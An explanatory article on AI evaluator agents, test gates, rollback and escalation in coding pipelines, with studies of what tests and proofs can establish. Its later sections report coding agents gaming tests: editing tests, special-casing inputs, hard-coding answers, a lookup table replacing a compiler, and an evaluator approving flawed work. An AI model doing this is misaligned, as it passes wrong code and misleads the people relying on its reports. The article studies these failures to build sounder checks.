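# Independent evaluator agents, automated rollback and human escalation

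## How the loop of work, checking, rollback and escalation runs

An evaluator agent is an AI system that checks another AI agent's work and returns a verdict. Software teams place evaluators, alongside ordinary automated tests, between the agents that write code and the systems that run it. Code that passes goes into use. Otherwise, the agent tries again, the team's tools discard the code and restore the last version that worked, or a person takes over the case. Teams use this arrangement mainly because agents now produce more code than people can read line by line. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, conclude that people should inspect the evidence about the code instead.

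### The parts of the loop

*Building effective agents*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, uses the word agent only for a system in which a language model directs its own steps and chooses its own tools. A coding agent reads and edits files, runs commands, takes in the results and continues until it reports that the task is finished. The model only produces text, which a surrounding program called the harness turns into actions before feeding the results back to the model. In a checking loop, the harness also runs the checks and applies the rules for what happens next.

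The worker is the agent that carries out the task; research papers also call it the builder, generator or producer. The evaluator is whatever checks the worker's output and returns a verdict. It may be a short script or a language model, and a language model in this role is called a model evaluator. A gate is a point that work cannot pass without a favourable verdict. Rollback returns a system to an earlier recorded state, and escalation hands a case, with its evidence, to a person who decides.

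The worker's own account is poor evidence of what it did. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a booking agent that reports in its last message that the flight is booked. The booking succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database.

### One task from start to finish

A hypothetical online shop has an endpoint, an address where other programs request data, that returns every order in one response. The responses get slower as the shop grows. The worker must add pagination so that the endpoint returns 50 orders at a time, with a cursor that marks where the next page begins.

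The change has to meet three criteria. It must pass the unit tests, small programs that each run one piece of the code on a known input and compare the result with the expected one. It must also pass the linter, which scans the source text for suspicious patterns and violations of the team's style rules. Finally, under a load of 200 requests a second, the endpoint must answer 95% of requests within 300 milliseconds. A one-minute load test sends 12,000 requests, so at most 600 may take longer.

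The harness accepts the task once these criteria are written down. In 2026, an engineer at Anthropic described a system in which the worker and the evaluator negotiated what "done" would mean before any coding began. They settled on 27 criteria for the level editor in a game-making program. Sion and April want a person to approve the criteria before the worker starts, because a worker that has already written its code could shape the criteria to fit it.

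Next the harness saves a checkpoint. This is easy for code, since version control software can restore any saved state of a project. The worker then makes its change in a separate copy while the live shop keeps running, and usually runs the tests itself along the way. When it reports that it has finished, the harness runs the checks again, starting with those that need the least time and setup. The linter takes seconds and the unit tests a few minutes, while the load test needs a running copy of the shop with realistic data.

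If the change fails any of the three checks, the verdict is to reject it. Anthropic's engineer used the same rule, with a hard threshold for each criterion. A check can also end without showing whether the work passes, for instance when the load generator crashes. The harness should then record an indeterminate verdict and repeat the check before attributing the failure to the worker.

Four exits lead on from the verdict:

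- Release puts the change into use, often through a canary release, in which a small share of the traffic gets the new version first and the team compares it with the old one.
- Revision sends the change back to the worker with a description of what failed.
- Rollback restores the checkpoint. Before release this only means discarding the worker's copy. After release it means putting the old version back in front of customers, and an e-mail that the new version has already sent stays sent.
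- Escalation stops the loop until a person has decided.

Suppose first that things go well. The worker's first version passes the unit tests, but the linter finds an unused variable. The harness returns the linter's message and the worker deletes the line. The second version passes the linter and the unit tests and answers 11,640 of the 12,000 requests (97%) in time. The harness releases it to 5% of the traffic, detects no more errors than on the old version over the next hour, and extends it to everyone without any person looking at the change.

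Now suppose an existing unit test requires every response to include the total number of orders. The worker's first version counts all the orders on each request. It passes the unit tests but fails the load test, with 81% of requests in time. The second version adds an index to the database and reaches 88%. The third drops the count and reaches 97%, but fails the unit test for the total. The harness allows three attempts (Sion and April also allowed three rounds of repair), so it restores the checkpoint and opens a case for the developer responsible for the endpoint, attaching the three versions, the failed checks and the measurements.

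The developer sees from the evidence that two of the requirements conflict. She could ask for a running total that the database keeps up to date, which might satisfy both, or she could drop the total. She finds that only an old report uses the total, so she removes it from the specification, corrects the unit test and starts a new task. A worker allowed to edit that test could have passed much sooner, but it would have been deciding what the shop wants.

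### Right and wrong verdicts

The work is either right or wrong, and the evaluator either accepts or rejects it, so a check that runs properly has four possible outcomes. Here they are with invented counts for 100 changes, of which 80 are right:

| | Evaluator accepts | Evaluator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Work is right | 72, correct acceptance | 8, false rejection |
| Work is wrong | 5, false acceptance | 15, correct rejection |

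This evaluator falsely rejects 8 of 80 correct changes (10%) and falsely accepts 5 of 20 wrong ones (25%). A team that watches the gate sees different proportions. Of the 77 changes the evaluator accepts, 5 are wrong (about 6%), and of the 23 it rejects, 8 are correct (about 35%). If the worker improves and the evaluator stays the same, the share of rejected changes that are correct rises, because fewer of the changes that reach the gate are wrong.

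Sion and April encountered both kinds of error. In one part of their study, they planted faults in small working services and counted how many each set of tests caught. Two of the faults involved details much like those of the shop's order list. One tied the pagination cursor to the login session instead of the user, and the other did the same to the key that prevents duplicate payments. Five runs gave 10 chances to catch these faults, and the worker's own tests caught none. The worker had handled both details correctly in its code but had not tested them, so a later change could have broken either one and still passed. Tests from a separate evaluator, which worked from the specification alone before reading the code, caught 6 out of 10.

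False rejections were far more common in the same study. All 15 of the worker's final programs were correct, yet a gate that accepted all the separate evaluator's tests as valid would have blocked 14 of them. A defect in the harness caused many of these rejections. The harness called every test without the arguments that some of them needed, so those tests crashed on every program, and it recorded the crashes as failures instead of indeterminate results. With the defect fixed, the gate blocked 8 of the 15, and when Sion and April counted only tests that their own reference program passed, it blocked 2.

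A false acceptance lets a fault reach customers, while a false rejection wastes an attempt, may trigger an unnecessary rollback, and can pressure a worker into changing correct code. That last harm did not occur in Sion and April's study, where in one case the worker replied that the test was broken and left its program unchanged.

### Where the arrangement comes from

The oldest precedent for separate checking is Glenford Myers's advice, in the standard textbook *The Art of Software Testing*, that programmers should avoid testing their own programs. According to Purdue University's notes on the book, he reasoned that programmers do not really want to find errors in their own code, and that someone who has misunderstood the requirements will probably carry the same misunderstanding into the tests. Lecture slides from the University of Auckland (2015) quote his comparison with writers who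 proofread their own work, but add that good writers revise a draft before they show it to anyone. The sensible reading is that programmers should test their own code but should not be the only ones who do. Myers also thought that the original programmer is the best person to fix the errors others find, and the loop's revision step divides the work in the same way.

Makers of critical software made the rule a formal practice. National Academies Press' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a chapter from a review of the Space Shuttle's software, defines verification as showing that the software matches its specification and validation as showing that it meets its operational goals. It divides independence into technical, managerial and financial independence. The US Navy had one laboratory write the software for its Trident submarines and another check it. The Air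 Force told the reviewers that findings arrived later the further the checkers were from daily development. The engineering association IEEE (2025) maintains a standard for the practice, IEEE 1012, which dates back to 1986 and sets stricter requirements where the stakes are higher.

DO-178C, the document aviation authorities use to approve aircraft software, requires more independent verification when a failure would be more serious. If a failure could be catastrophic, the software must meet 71 objectives, and someone other than the author must verify 30 of them. If a failure would be minor, there are 26 objectives, and only 2 need independent verification. It is uncertain how far this supports a similar grading for AI agents. Holloway and Graydon (2018) tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind the document in *Explicate ’78* and often found none on record. The experts who revised the document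 agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but agreed much less on why they were needed or why a given objective belonged to a given level.

The automatic parts of the loop come from continuous integration, the practice of merging every programmer's changes into a shared version at least daily and testing each merge automatically. Fowler's *Continuous Integration* (2024), which revises an article from 2001, describes most of them. One failing test fails the whole build ("99.9% green is still red"), and the usual remedy is to remove the faulty change and return to the last good version. Some teams hold each change on a side branch until the tests pass, which acts as a gate. According to *Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction*, a test broken by a change at Google starts to fail within one to two hours. One program then looks for the change responsible, and another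 can reverse it. Automatic reversal needs care because the search can identify the wrong change. In *SafeRevert*, Nickell (2024) asks how much evidence a machine should have before it reverses a programmer's work, and tests several answers on 34,000 breaking changes.

None of these systems used a language model as the judge. That came with the evaluator-optimizer pattern, in which one model call produces an answer and another criticises it, repeatedly. Anthropic published sample code for the pattern in *Evaluator optimizer* (2024), and its *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* lists it among the three patterns the company sees most often in production. But a model does not evaluate work the way a test suite does. In early runs of the 2026 system, Anthropic's engineer saw the evaluator find real problems, decide they were minor, and approve the work.

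### Gates, benchmarks and training

People also use evaluators to score models on benchmarks and to reward them in training. The evaluator can be identical, down to the test files, but its verdict has different consequences.

A benchmark runs an agent on many tasks, often several times each, and reports an average. The agent's work is usually not put to use, so a test that wrongly fails a good solution lowers the score slightly but doesn't affect customers. A gate accepts or rejects one change at a time. An agent that succeeds on 75% of a benchmark's tasks may still have got a particular change wrong, and the average doesn't show whether it did. In training, developers use the evaluator's verdicts to adjust the model so that whatever scored well becomes more likely. If the evaluator repeatedly makes the same error, the model can learn the behavior that the error rewards.

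A gate doesn't change the model's weights, but Sion and April point out that a test suite which ends the loop still works as a reward within the run, because the worker keeps revising until the visible tests pass. Many more programs pass those tests than meet the specification, so Sion and April's harness returned the failing input, the observed behaviour and the broken requirement to the worker, but withheld the test code.

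## What unit tests, linters, load tests and proofs can establish

An objective test reaches its verdict by running a program against a fixed criterion. Someone has to choose the criterion, but after that the verdict doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Each kind of test examines one aspect of the work, and a pass is evidence about that aspect only. A change as small as the shop's pagination can contain a wrong comparison, a missing sort order and a slow query, and no single check is likely to find all three.

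### Unit and integration tests

Suppose a unit test calls the pagination function on orders numbered 1 to 120 to fetch the page after order 50. The function should return orders 51 to 100. If the worker wrote "at least 50" instead of "above 50", the page starts with order 50 again and the test fails.

In that test the orders sit in a list that the test's author has already sorted. The real endpoint reads them from a database, which may return rows in any order unless the query specifies one. If the worker left that out of the query, some orders could appear twice and others never, even though every unit test passed. An integration test, which runs several parts together, can expose this fault by running the endpoint against a real database. Small tables often return rows in the order they were inserted, so the test should insert the orders out of sequence. The integration test would still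 miss the fault from Sion and April's study that ties the cursor to the login session, unless the test included logging out between two pages.

Passing tests show that the code produced the expected results on the tested inputs in the test environment. Readers can reasonably extend that conclusion to other inputs if the tests include the cases where the behaviour changes, such as an empty shop, exactly 50 orders, and 51, but much less so if every test uses the same easy list.

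### Where the expected result comes from

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) divides a test into an input, the program, its output, and the test oracle, which decides whether the output is correct. In the paper's example, a function that checks for leap years returns "false" for 1900. To judge that answer, the oracle needs the rule that years divisible by 100 are not leap years unless they are also divisible by 400. This rule is well known, but for most programs nobody has the right answers in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of effort. Researchers call this the test oracle problem.

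Some tests can find errors without knowing the exact correct output. A metamorphic relation compares related runs of the same program. For example, if the shop joins all its pages of orders together, the resulting list must be the same whether each page holds 50 orders or 20. Differential testing compares two programs that should agree. The old endpoint returned every order in one response, so the joined pages must match that response. This comparison catches a dropped order even if nobody knows what page seven should contain. But the test still passes if both versions list cancelled orders that the specification excludes.

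Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies in which language models wrote oracles or acted as them, and classified each study by the basis for its verdicts: a specification, an earlier version, another implementation, a person's criteria, or only what the model learned in training. In just over half the studies, the verdicts did not rest on a specification. They argue on conceptual grounds, not from measured error rates, that the basis for a verdict limits how far anyone should trust it.

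Tests for new code are riskiest when they are derived from the code itself. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) measured what happens when that code is wrong. They took 145 changes that developers had merged into three Python projects and planted small faults that the projects' own tests missed. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 write tests from each faulty version without seeing the correct one, then ran every test on both versions.

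| Result of the generated test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails on the faulty code, passes on the correct code | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes on the faulty code, fails on the correct code | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

So the tests required the faulty behavior between three and seven times as often as they revealed it. In one SciPy case, the planted fault inverted a check for a missing optimizer, and the generated test required the default call to raise an error. If someone later corrects the code, that test will fail and the correction will look like the mistake. Between 83% and 91% of such tests still passed with their fault present at the end of the project history that Charoosaei and colleagues followed.

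The procedure explains part of the imbalance. The model had up to six turns to revise each test until it passed on the faulty code. This followed the practice of existing test generators, which would have discarded the tests that revealed the faults. But a worker that writes tests for its own code and adjusts them until they pass does much the same thing. The exact percentages depend on one small model and on planted faults, so they are a poor guide to other workers. The direction of the error is more reliable, since it held in all three projects and for every common type of planted fault.

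### Coverage and mutation analysis

Teams also need to know whether their tests would detect a fault. The usual measure is coverage, the share of the code's lines or branches that run during the tests. Tests cannot find a fault in code that never runs, so low coverage is informative. High coverage is less so, because a line can run without any test checking its result.

Mutation analysis directly measures how well tests detect faults. A tool makes one small faulty change to the program at a time, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to" or altering a constant, and reruns the tests. Each changed version is called a mutant, and it counts as killed if at least one test fails. The mutation score is the number of mutants killed divided by the number that change the program's behaviour.

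Suppose a pagination function selects the orders numbered above a cursor and keeps the first 50. If it selected more than 50, it also returns the number of the last order on the page as the next cursor. One test requests the first page of 120 orders and checks that it holds 50, which already gives 100% line coverage. A second test follows the cursors to the end and compares the collected orders with the full list. A third uses exactly 100 orders and checks that the second page has no next cursor.

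| Planted fault | Effect | First test only | First two tests | All three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 51 orders | Pages are too long | killed | killed | killed |
| Select orders numbered at or above the cursor | Later pages repeat an order | missed | killed | killed |
| Take the cursor from the first order on the page | Pages overlap | missed | killed | killed |
| Never return a cursor | Nobody gets past page one | missed | killed | killed |
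| Return a cursor when exactly 50 orders remain | The last page is empty | missed | missed | killed |
| Take the cursor from the 50th order on the page | None | – | – | – |
| **Mutation score** | | **1/5 = 20%** | **4/5 = 80%** | **5/5 = 100%** |

The sixth mutant is equivalent to the original, because the function only returns a cursor when the page is full, and on a full page the 50th order is the last one. No test can detect this mutant, so it doesn't count. Spotting equivalent mutants is hard, and no procedure can do it for all programs. Charoosaei and colleagues approximated one by keeping a mutant only if a language model could write, within eight attempts, a test that detected it.

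Even established test suites miss many mutants. In the code around the changes that Charoosaei and colleagues chose, the projects' own tests killed 59% of mutants in SciPy, 54% in Qiskit and 16% in pandas. These figures understate the overall quality of the suites, because existing tests did not fully cover the changes chosen for the study.

Tests with a high mutation score can still miss realistic faults. In the experiments by Sion and April, the worker's tests had a median mutation score of 95% but caught only 85% of the faults that people and other models had designed to be realistic. Mutation tools alter existing code, so they rarely produce the kind of fault that comes from misunderstanding a requirement.

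It is less clear which measure, coverage or mutation score, better predicts whether tests find real bugs. Older studies of mostly human-written tests found that much of the apparent value of both measures came from the size of the test suite. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) examined 101,123 tests that 11 language models had written for 318 Java methods with known bugs. When the models wrote their tests from the corrected code, those with higher average branch coverage found more of the bugs, as did those with higher mutation scores (the correlation was 0.86 for both measures). Suite size explained little. However, these correlations rest on only 13 model configurations, and among test suites from a single model both measures were weak predictors.

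When the models were given the buggy code instead, coverage no longer predicted anything useful. Mutation analysis did not apply, because it requires a test suite that passes before the tool plants a fault, and a test that exposes the existing bug fails. A gate faces the same problem, since it can't assume that the worker's code is correct. Mutation analysis is still more useful than coverage for a gate, mainly because it lists the surviving mutants. Each survivor that isn't equivalent to the original code points to a test somebody should add, whereas 100% coverage doesn't show which tests are missing.

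### Linters and type checkers

A type checker, like a linter, reads source code without running it. It checks that values are used only where the code accepts their type. Both tools examine every line, including lines no test reaches.

In the shop, the cursor arrives as text in a web address, while order numbers are numeric. Some languages silently convert one type to the other before comparing them, and if they convert the number to text, "9" comes after "10". A type checker reports the mismatch before anyone runs the program. If the worker computes the next cursor but forgets to return it, a linter can report the unused variable.

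Neither a linter nor a type checker will flag code that tests for "at or above the cursor" when it should test for "above the cursor", because both versions are tidy and compare a number with a number. A pass shows only that the code contains none of the patterns on the linter's list and that the types agree as far as the programmers declared them. Most of these tools also let a programmer exempt a line with a special comment, so the gate should check for new exemptions as well as warnings.

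### Load tests

A load test sends many requests to a running system and measures its latency, throughput and error rate. Latency is the time between sending a request and receiving the full answer. Throughput is the number of requests the system answers per second, and the error rate is the share of requests that end in an error or get no answer. The 95th-percentile latency is the time within which 95% of requests finish, and the shop's criterion limits it to 300 milliseconds at a load of 200 requests a second.

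Percentiles are better than averages here because an average can look acceptable even when a minority of requests are slow. If 94% of requests take 100 milliseconds and 6% take two seconds, the average is only 214 milliseconds, but the shop's percentile criterion correctly rejects that version.

Latency can mislead without the other two measures. An endpoint that answers every tenth request with an error page in five milliseconds will seem faster than one that works, so the load test should count errors as late answers. Throughput matters because a shortfall accumulates. If the shop can answer only 180 of the 200 requests that arrive each second, the queue grows by 20 a second and reaches 1,200 after a minute, when a new request has to wait almost seven seconds. Some load generators never reveal this because they wait for each answer before sending the next request, so they slow down with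 the shop. The harness should confirm that the generator sent 200 requests a second.

The load test caught the version that was correct but slow because it counted all the orders on every request. It would pass a version that sends everybody the same stored page. It can also miss slowness that appears only with more data, such as when a customer has a hundred times as many orders as anyone in the test database.

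A pass from a load test is less certain than a pass from a unit test, because two measurements of the same code usually differ. Other programs compete for the processor and the network. A freshly started server has empty caches. Some language runtimes compile the most heavily used code only after it has run for a while, and many pause occasionally to reclaim memory.

When a version is near the limit, chance can decide whether it passes a load test. Suppose each request has a 5% chance of being late, independently of the others. In a test of 12,000 requests, the expected number of late answers is 600, the maximum the criterion allows, and the standard deviation is √(12,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 24. Most runs will produce between 550 and 650 late answers, and about half of all runs will pass. Real runs vary more because slow requests come in clusters. A single two-second pause delays about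 400 requests, two-thirds of the 600 allowed.

A sensible load test criterion includes a procedure that allows for variation in the measurements. The harness first sends traffic for about a minute without recording it, to warm the caches. It then makes several runs and takes the median, so that one pause doesn't determine the result. The team should set the number of runs beforehand, because repeating a borderline test until it passes will eventually let almost anything through.

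Comparison with the old version removes much of the remaining noise. Suppose a later change adds a currency to each order, and the harness measures the old and new versions in turn on the same machine, five times each:

| 95th-percentile latency (ms) | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Pair 5 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 241 | 263 | 238 | 255 | 247 | 247 |
| New version | 262 | 281 | 259 | 270 | 266 | 266 |
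| Difference | +21 | +18 | +21 | +15 | +19 | +19 |

The old version's results span 25 milliseconds, more than the typical difference between the versions, so someone who saw only one run of each could easily draw the wrong conclusion. Comparing the runs in pairs makes the slowdown clear, because whatever slowed the machine during a pair affected both versions. The new version still meets the 300-millisecond limit, but it is about 8% slower, and ten changes like it would roughly double the latency. A team might therefore also require that no change raise the median by more than, say, 10%, and periodically review the absolute latency to catch a slow drift.

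### Formal proof

A formal proof can show that a program has a property on every possible input, whereas tests check only a sample of inputs. A programmer or an agent writes down the property, and a tool turns the program and the property into logical statements called proof obligations. If the tool proves every obligation, the program has the property.

For the shop, the property might be that following the cursors from the start returns every order exactly once. Proving this rules out the repeated order at a page boundary for shops of any size, without anyone having to find a test case that exposes it. But the proof assumes that the list doesn't change between requests. If the shop sorts orders by their latest update, newest first, an order that changes between two requests can move from page two to page one, and a program that has already read page one will never receive it, even though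 the proof is valid. The proof also has no bearing on the 300-millisecond limit.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports a much larger trial of the method at the German security company secunet. AI agents wrote encryption routines, secure network protocols and a messaging client in SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada suited to formal analysis. They also wrote the tests and the formal properties, and the proof tool GNATprove checked whether the code had those properties. A human supervisor gave general direction and reviewed the results but wrote no code or proofs. The finished collection had about 78,000 lines, including one component that a person had written, and GNATprove verified all 49,280 proof obligations.

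The proofs established more for some components than for others. For the hash functions, the AES cipher and the X25519 key exchange, GNATprove proved that the code computes the intended function, as defined by a mathematical model. For every network protocol and every encryption scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, it proved only that the code was free of run-time errors such as reading outside an array. That rules out a notorious class of security holes, but such code can still compute the wrong result.

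Philipp therefore backed the proofs with weaker checks, using published test vectors (inputs paired with known correct outputs) and trial connections to other developers' programs. These checks found faults in fully proved code. In FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme with several security levels, the agent's encoder always packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest level. All the proof obligations held and the code passed the test vectors for the smallest level, so only the vectors for the larger levels exposed the fault.

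The agent put two fields in the wrong order when deriving the encryption keys for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. The initial handshake worked because it didn't use those keys, but the first encrypted packet failed against OpenSSH, a widely used independent implementation. A test between two copies of the agent's own program would have passed, because both would have derived the same wrong keys.

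The tool missed both faults because nobody had stated the relevant property for it to prove. The human reviewer's main job in such a system is to compare the specification with the standard it should express, which is harder because the agent wrote the specification too. The proofs also depend on assumptions about the compiler and about parts that GNATprove didn't analyse, such as the source of random numbers. They don't cover timing, and encryption code can leak a secret if it runs slightly longer for some keys than for others, so Philipp measured this with separate tools and made the result a pass/fail gate.

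The FrodoKEM component took about six hours of supervision, whereas a junior developer took six weeks to write and prove a similar one by hand. Philipp estimates that it took 20 to 40 times less effort, but regards this single comparison as only illustrative. If other teams find anything similar, proof will become practical for ordinary software whose requirements people can state precisely. It would suit the no-duplicates rule for pagination, but not the requirement that an order history be convenient to read, which is too imprecise to prove.

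### Passing the tests and being acceptable

Much of the evidence on the difference between passing tests and producing acceptable work comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the agent gets a bug report or feature request and the code as it stood at the time. Its patch passes if it satisfies tests from the project's own solution and breaks none of the older tests. The agent doesn't see the tests that decide the result.

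In *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the projects whether they would accept 296 passing patches from five AI models. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and were not told which submissions came from an AI. They accepted only 68% of the human patches. To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a rate of 34% counted as 50%.

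After the adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points higher on the automated tests than with the maintainers (standard error 2.7 points). Without it, the gap was 35 points. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of these patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, which a stricter linter might partly catch. Others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the reported problem.

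The study probably overstates the gap for a working team. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after review. The 50% figure is also dated, because the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models are considerably stronger. However, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favored the agents. The reasons for rejection are still relevant to a gate, because a project's tests check the same things even when the model improves.

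Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six experienced engineers reviewing each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 problems (59.4%).

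In 49 cases the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, but the problem description never mentioned that name, so a correct patch that used another name failed. In another 26 cases the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. For example, the description of a problem from the mathematics library SymPy covered one bug, but the tests came from a patch that had fixed three.

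In a small side check of patches that had failed the tests, METR's maintainers found far fewer wrongful rejections, with valid patches for only 1 of 27 problems. The two results are compatible because OpenAI deliberately examined problems that a strong model kept failing, where defective tests are more common. A team can check its own gate the same way, by having someone read any test that capable workers repeatedly fail.

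OpenAI's other reason was contamination, meaning that models had seen the problems or their solutions in training. Every leading model OpenAI examined could reproduce some original fixes or details of the problem text. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. On one, its reasoning included the version of the web framework Django that had introduced a parameter the tests required. Contamination matters less for a gate on a private codebase, where the solution to a new task doesn't exist yet, but defective tests matter just as much there.

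OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public problems. Human reviewers judged 249 (34%) to be broken, and a review by AI agents under human supervision flagged 200 (27%). Many again had tests that were too strict. The two reviews differed most over tests so thin that an incomplete fix could pass. Thin tests were the human reviewers' most common label for 9.4% of the tasks, against 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Specialists had assembled both benchmarks with care, so a company's everyday test suite is unlikely to be more reliable.

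### Checks that did not run on the right version

A check can establish something about a change only if it ran on the changed code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) treats this as a separate question from whether the check is any good. A test suite may time out on an overloaded machine, or a linter may examine an outdated copy of the code. Either can produce a pass or fail result that carries no information about the change.

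An evaluator with only two verdicts has to misreport these cases. If it records a failure, the worker starts repairing code that may be correct. Sion and April's harness recorded failures for 282 tests that it had called incorrectly. If the evaluator records a pass, unchecked code goes through the gate. Some test runners report success when they find no tests to run, so renaming a folder can make a whole suite appear to pass.

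The indeterminate verdict avoids both mistakes by keeping the change from passing the gate without counting against the worker. It also keeps unusable runs from distorting the statistics. Charoosaei and colleagues excluded mutants when the test run crashed, ran out of time or had no relevant test file. In pandas this removed 2,535 of 20,006 mutants, and the tests killed 2,792 of the rest, or 16%. Counting the excluded mutants as kills would have raised the score to 27%. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) found a more extreme case. Suites written by DeepSeek models covered almost 100% of the lines when they ran, but they didn't run for 75% to 93% of the classes.

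Misleading verdicts are common enough to plan for. Jarmak cites a study by Ge and Zhang of 1,960 open-source Java projects. When developers reran an automated build and its tests without changing the code, the outcome changed in 68% of cases. They reran only 3.2% of builds, presumably the ones they already distrusted. These figures imply that about 2% of all builds were visibly unreliable, but the true share could be higher because nobody reran the others.

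Jarmak's remedy is to record, for each verdict, the exact version of the code, the version of the check, the environment in which it ran and the raw result. A pass then applies only to that version of the code. If the worker edits the code after the load test, the new version has no load-test result, even if the edit looks harmless. Repeating a check adds a new record and keeps the old one, so the records show when a check passed only on the fourth try.

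Sometimes a check can't run because of the worker's change. If the new version of the shop crashes at startup, the load test can't begin, and repeating it won't help. To determine whether the change is at fault, the harness can run the same check on the last released version. If the load test fails to start there too, the testing setup is broken and the verdict on the change stays indeterminate. If it runs normally on the old version but repeatedly fails to start on the new one, the change is the likely cause and the harness can reject it.

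## Workers that pass the tests without doing the task

A test can run properly, on the right version of the code, and still pass work that doesn't do what the specification asks. The risk grows when the worker can see the test and keeps revising its work until the test passes.

### Tests as rewards

The loop ends when the worker's code passes the visible tests, so the tests act as a reward within the task. The harness sends every version that fails back to the worker and keeps the first one that passes, however the worker produced it.

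Suppose the visible tests for the shop's pagination all use the same list of 120 orders. A program that follows the specification passes them, but so does one that works only when the order numbers have no gaps, or one that stores the three expected pages. Each extra round gives the worker another chance to produce a program that passes for the wrong reason. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent scores well on a measure without serving the measure's purpose.

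A team can estimate how much the visible tests overstate a worker's success by keeping other tests hidden from it. The evaluation gap is the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden tests. Suppose a worker makes ten changes, each with 20 visible and 20 hidden tests, and passes every visible test. Six of the changes also pass all their hidden tests, three fail one each, and the last passes only 5 of 20. The worker therefore passes 182 of the 200 hidden tests (91%), and the gap is 9 percentage points. But only six of the ten changes pass every hidden test, so the gap is 40 points if the team counts whole changes. The 40-point figure matters more for a gate, which has to accept or reject each change as a whole.

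### Three causes of a misleading pass

A worker may write code to pass the tests without doing the task. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write a C compiler. OpenAI's Codex agent wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it produced a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of them and none of the hidden ones. The harness kept whichever version scored highest on the visible tests, so its selection rule was partly responsible for the table replacing the compiler.

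A worker can also pass the tests without taking a shortcut, if it misreads the specification and writes both the code and the tests from that misreading. Suppose the shop's specification says that orders appear "newest first", meaning most recently placed, and the worker takes it to mean most recently changed. Its code and its test both use the wrong order, so the test passes. The SSH fault in Philipp's study was of this kind, and two copies of the agent's program would both have had it.

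The tests may also cover too little. Under human supervision, Claude Opus 4.6 built a 186,000-line C compiler using a standard collection of more than 900 test programs. The compiler passes all of them. When Zhao and colleagues tried it on SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all of the gap came from hidden tests containing invalid programs, such as ones that call a function with too many arguments. A C compiler should reject these, but this one compiled them silently. The standard collection checks only that valid programs run correctly.

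These causes need different remedies. Locking the test files would have stopped neither the "newest first" error nor the compiler's silence about invalid programs.

### Tests that contradict the specification

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) isolates the habit of working to the test by using tasks that no honest worker can pass. It takes 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 self-contained problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition-style exercises, and alters their tests to contradict the specification. In one variant, a single test requires a wrong value. In the other, the suite requires both the right value and a wrong one. Workers were told to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed, so any pass shows that the worker took a shortcut.

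The trial covered eight models. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the contradictory tasks, and o3 passed 49%. Shortcuts were much rarer on the self-contained problems, where GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of those with one wrong value.

Zhong and colleagues found four kinds of shortcut: editing the tests, changing how values are compared for equality, recording earlier calls so that the same call returns a different result, and treating the test's input as a special case. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four kinds.

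Stricter instructions greatly reduced shortcuts on the simpler problems. GPT-5 took shortcuts on 92% of the contradictory LiveCodeBench problems with looser instructions, but on only 1% with the strictest. The rate for o3 fell from more than 85% to 33%. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's rate fell only from 66% to 54%.

These rates show what workers do when a test is wrong, not how they behave in everyday work, where most tests agree with the specification. But OpenAI's audits found that wrong tests are common even in carefully built benchmarks. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, encountered wrong tests without planting them. They gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard problems, of which nine had tests that rejected valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. Codex hard-coded answers in four of those nine, Claude Code in three and Gemini CLI in two. On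 the other 145 problems, the counts were one, three and none. Nine problems make a small sample, but the difference is so large that repairing bad tests looks like one of the better protections against shortcuts.

### Tests that combine features

SpecBench uses sound tests and measures whether passing them means the program works. Its 30 tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Each visible test exercises one feature, and most hidden tests combine several. For a database, the visible tests join tables, group rows and filter groups separately, while a hidden test does all three in one query. The specification requires the combinations, and a reference program passes both sets.

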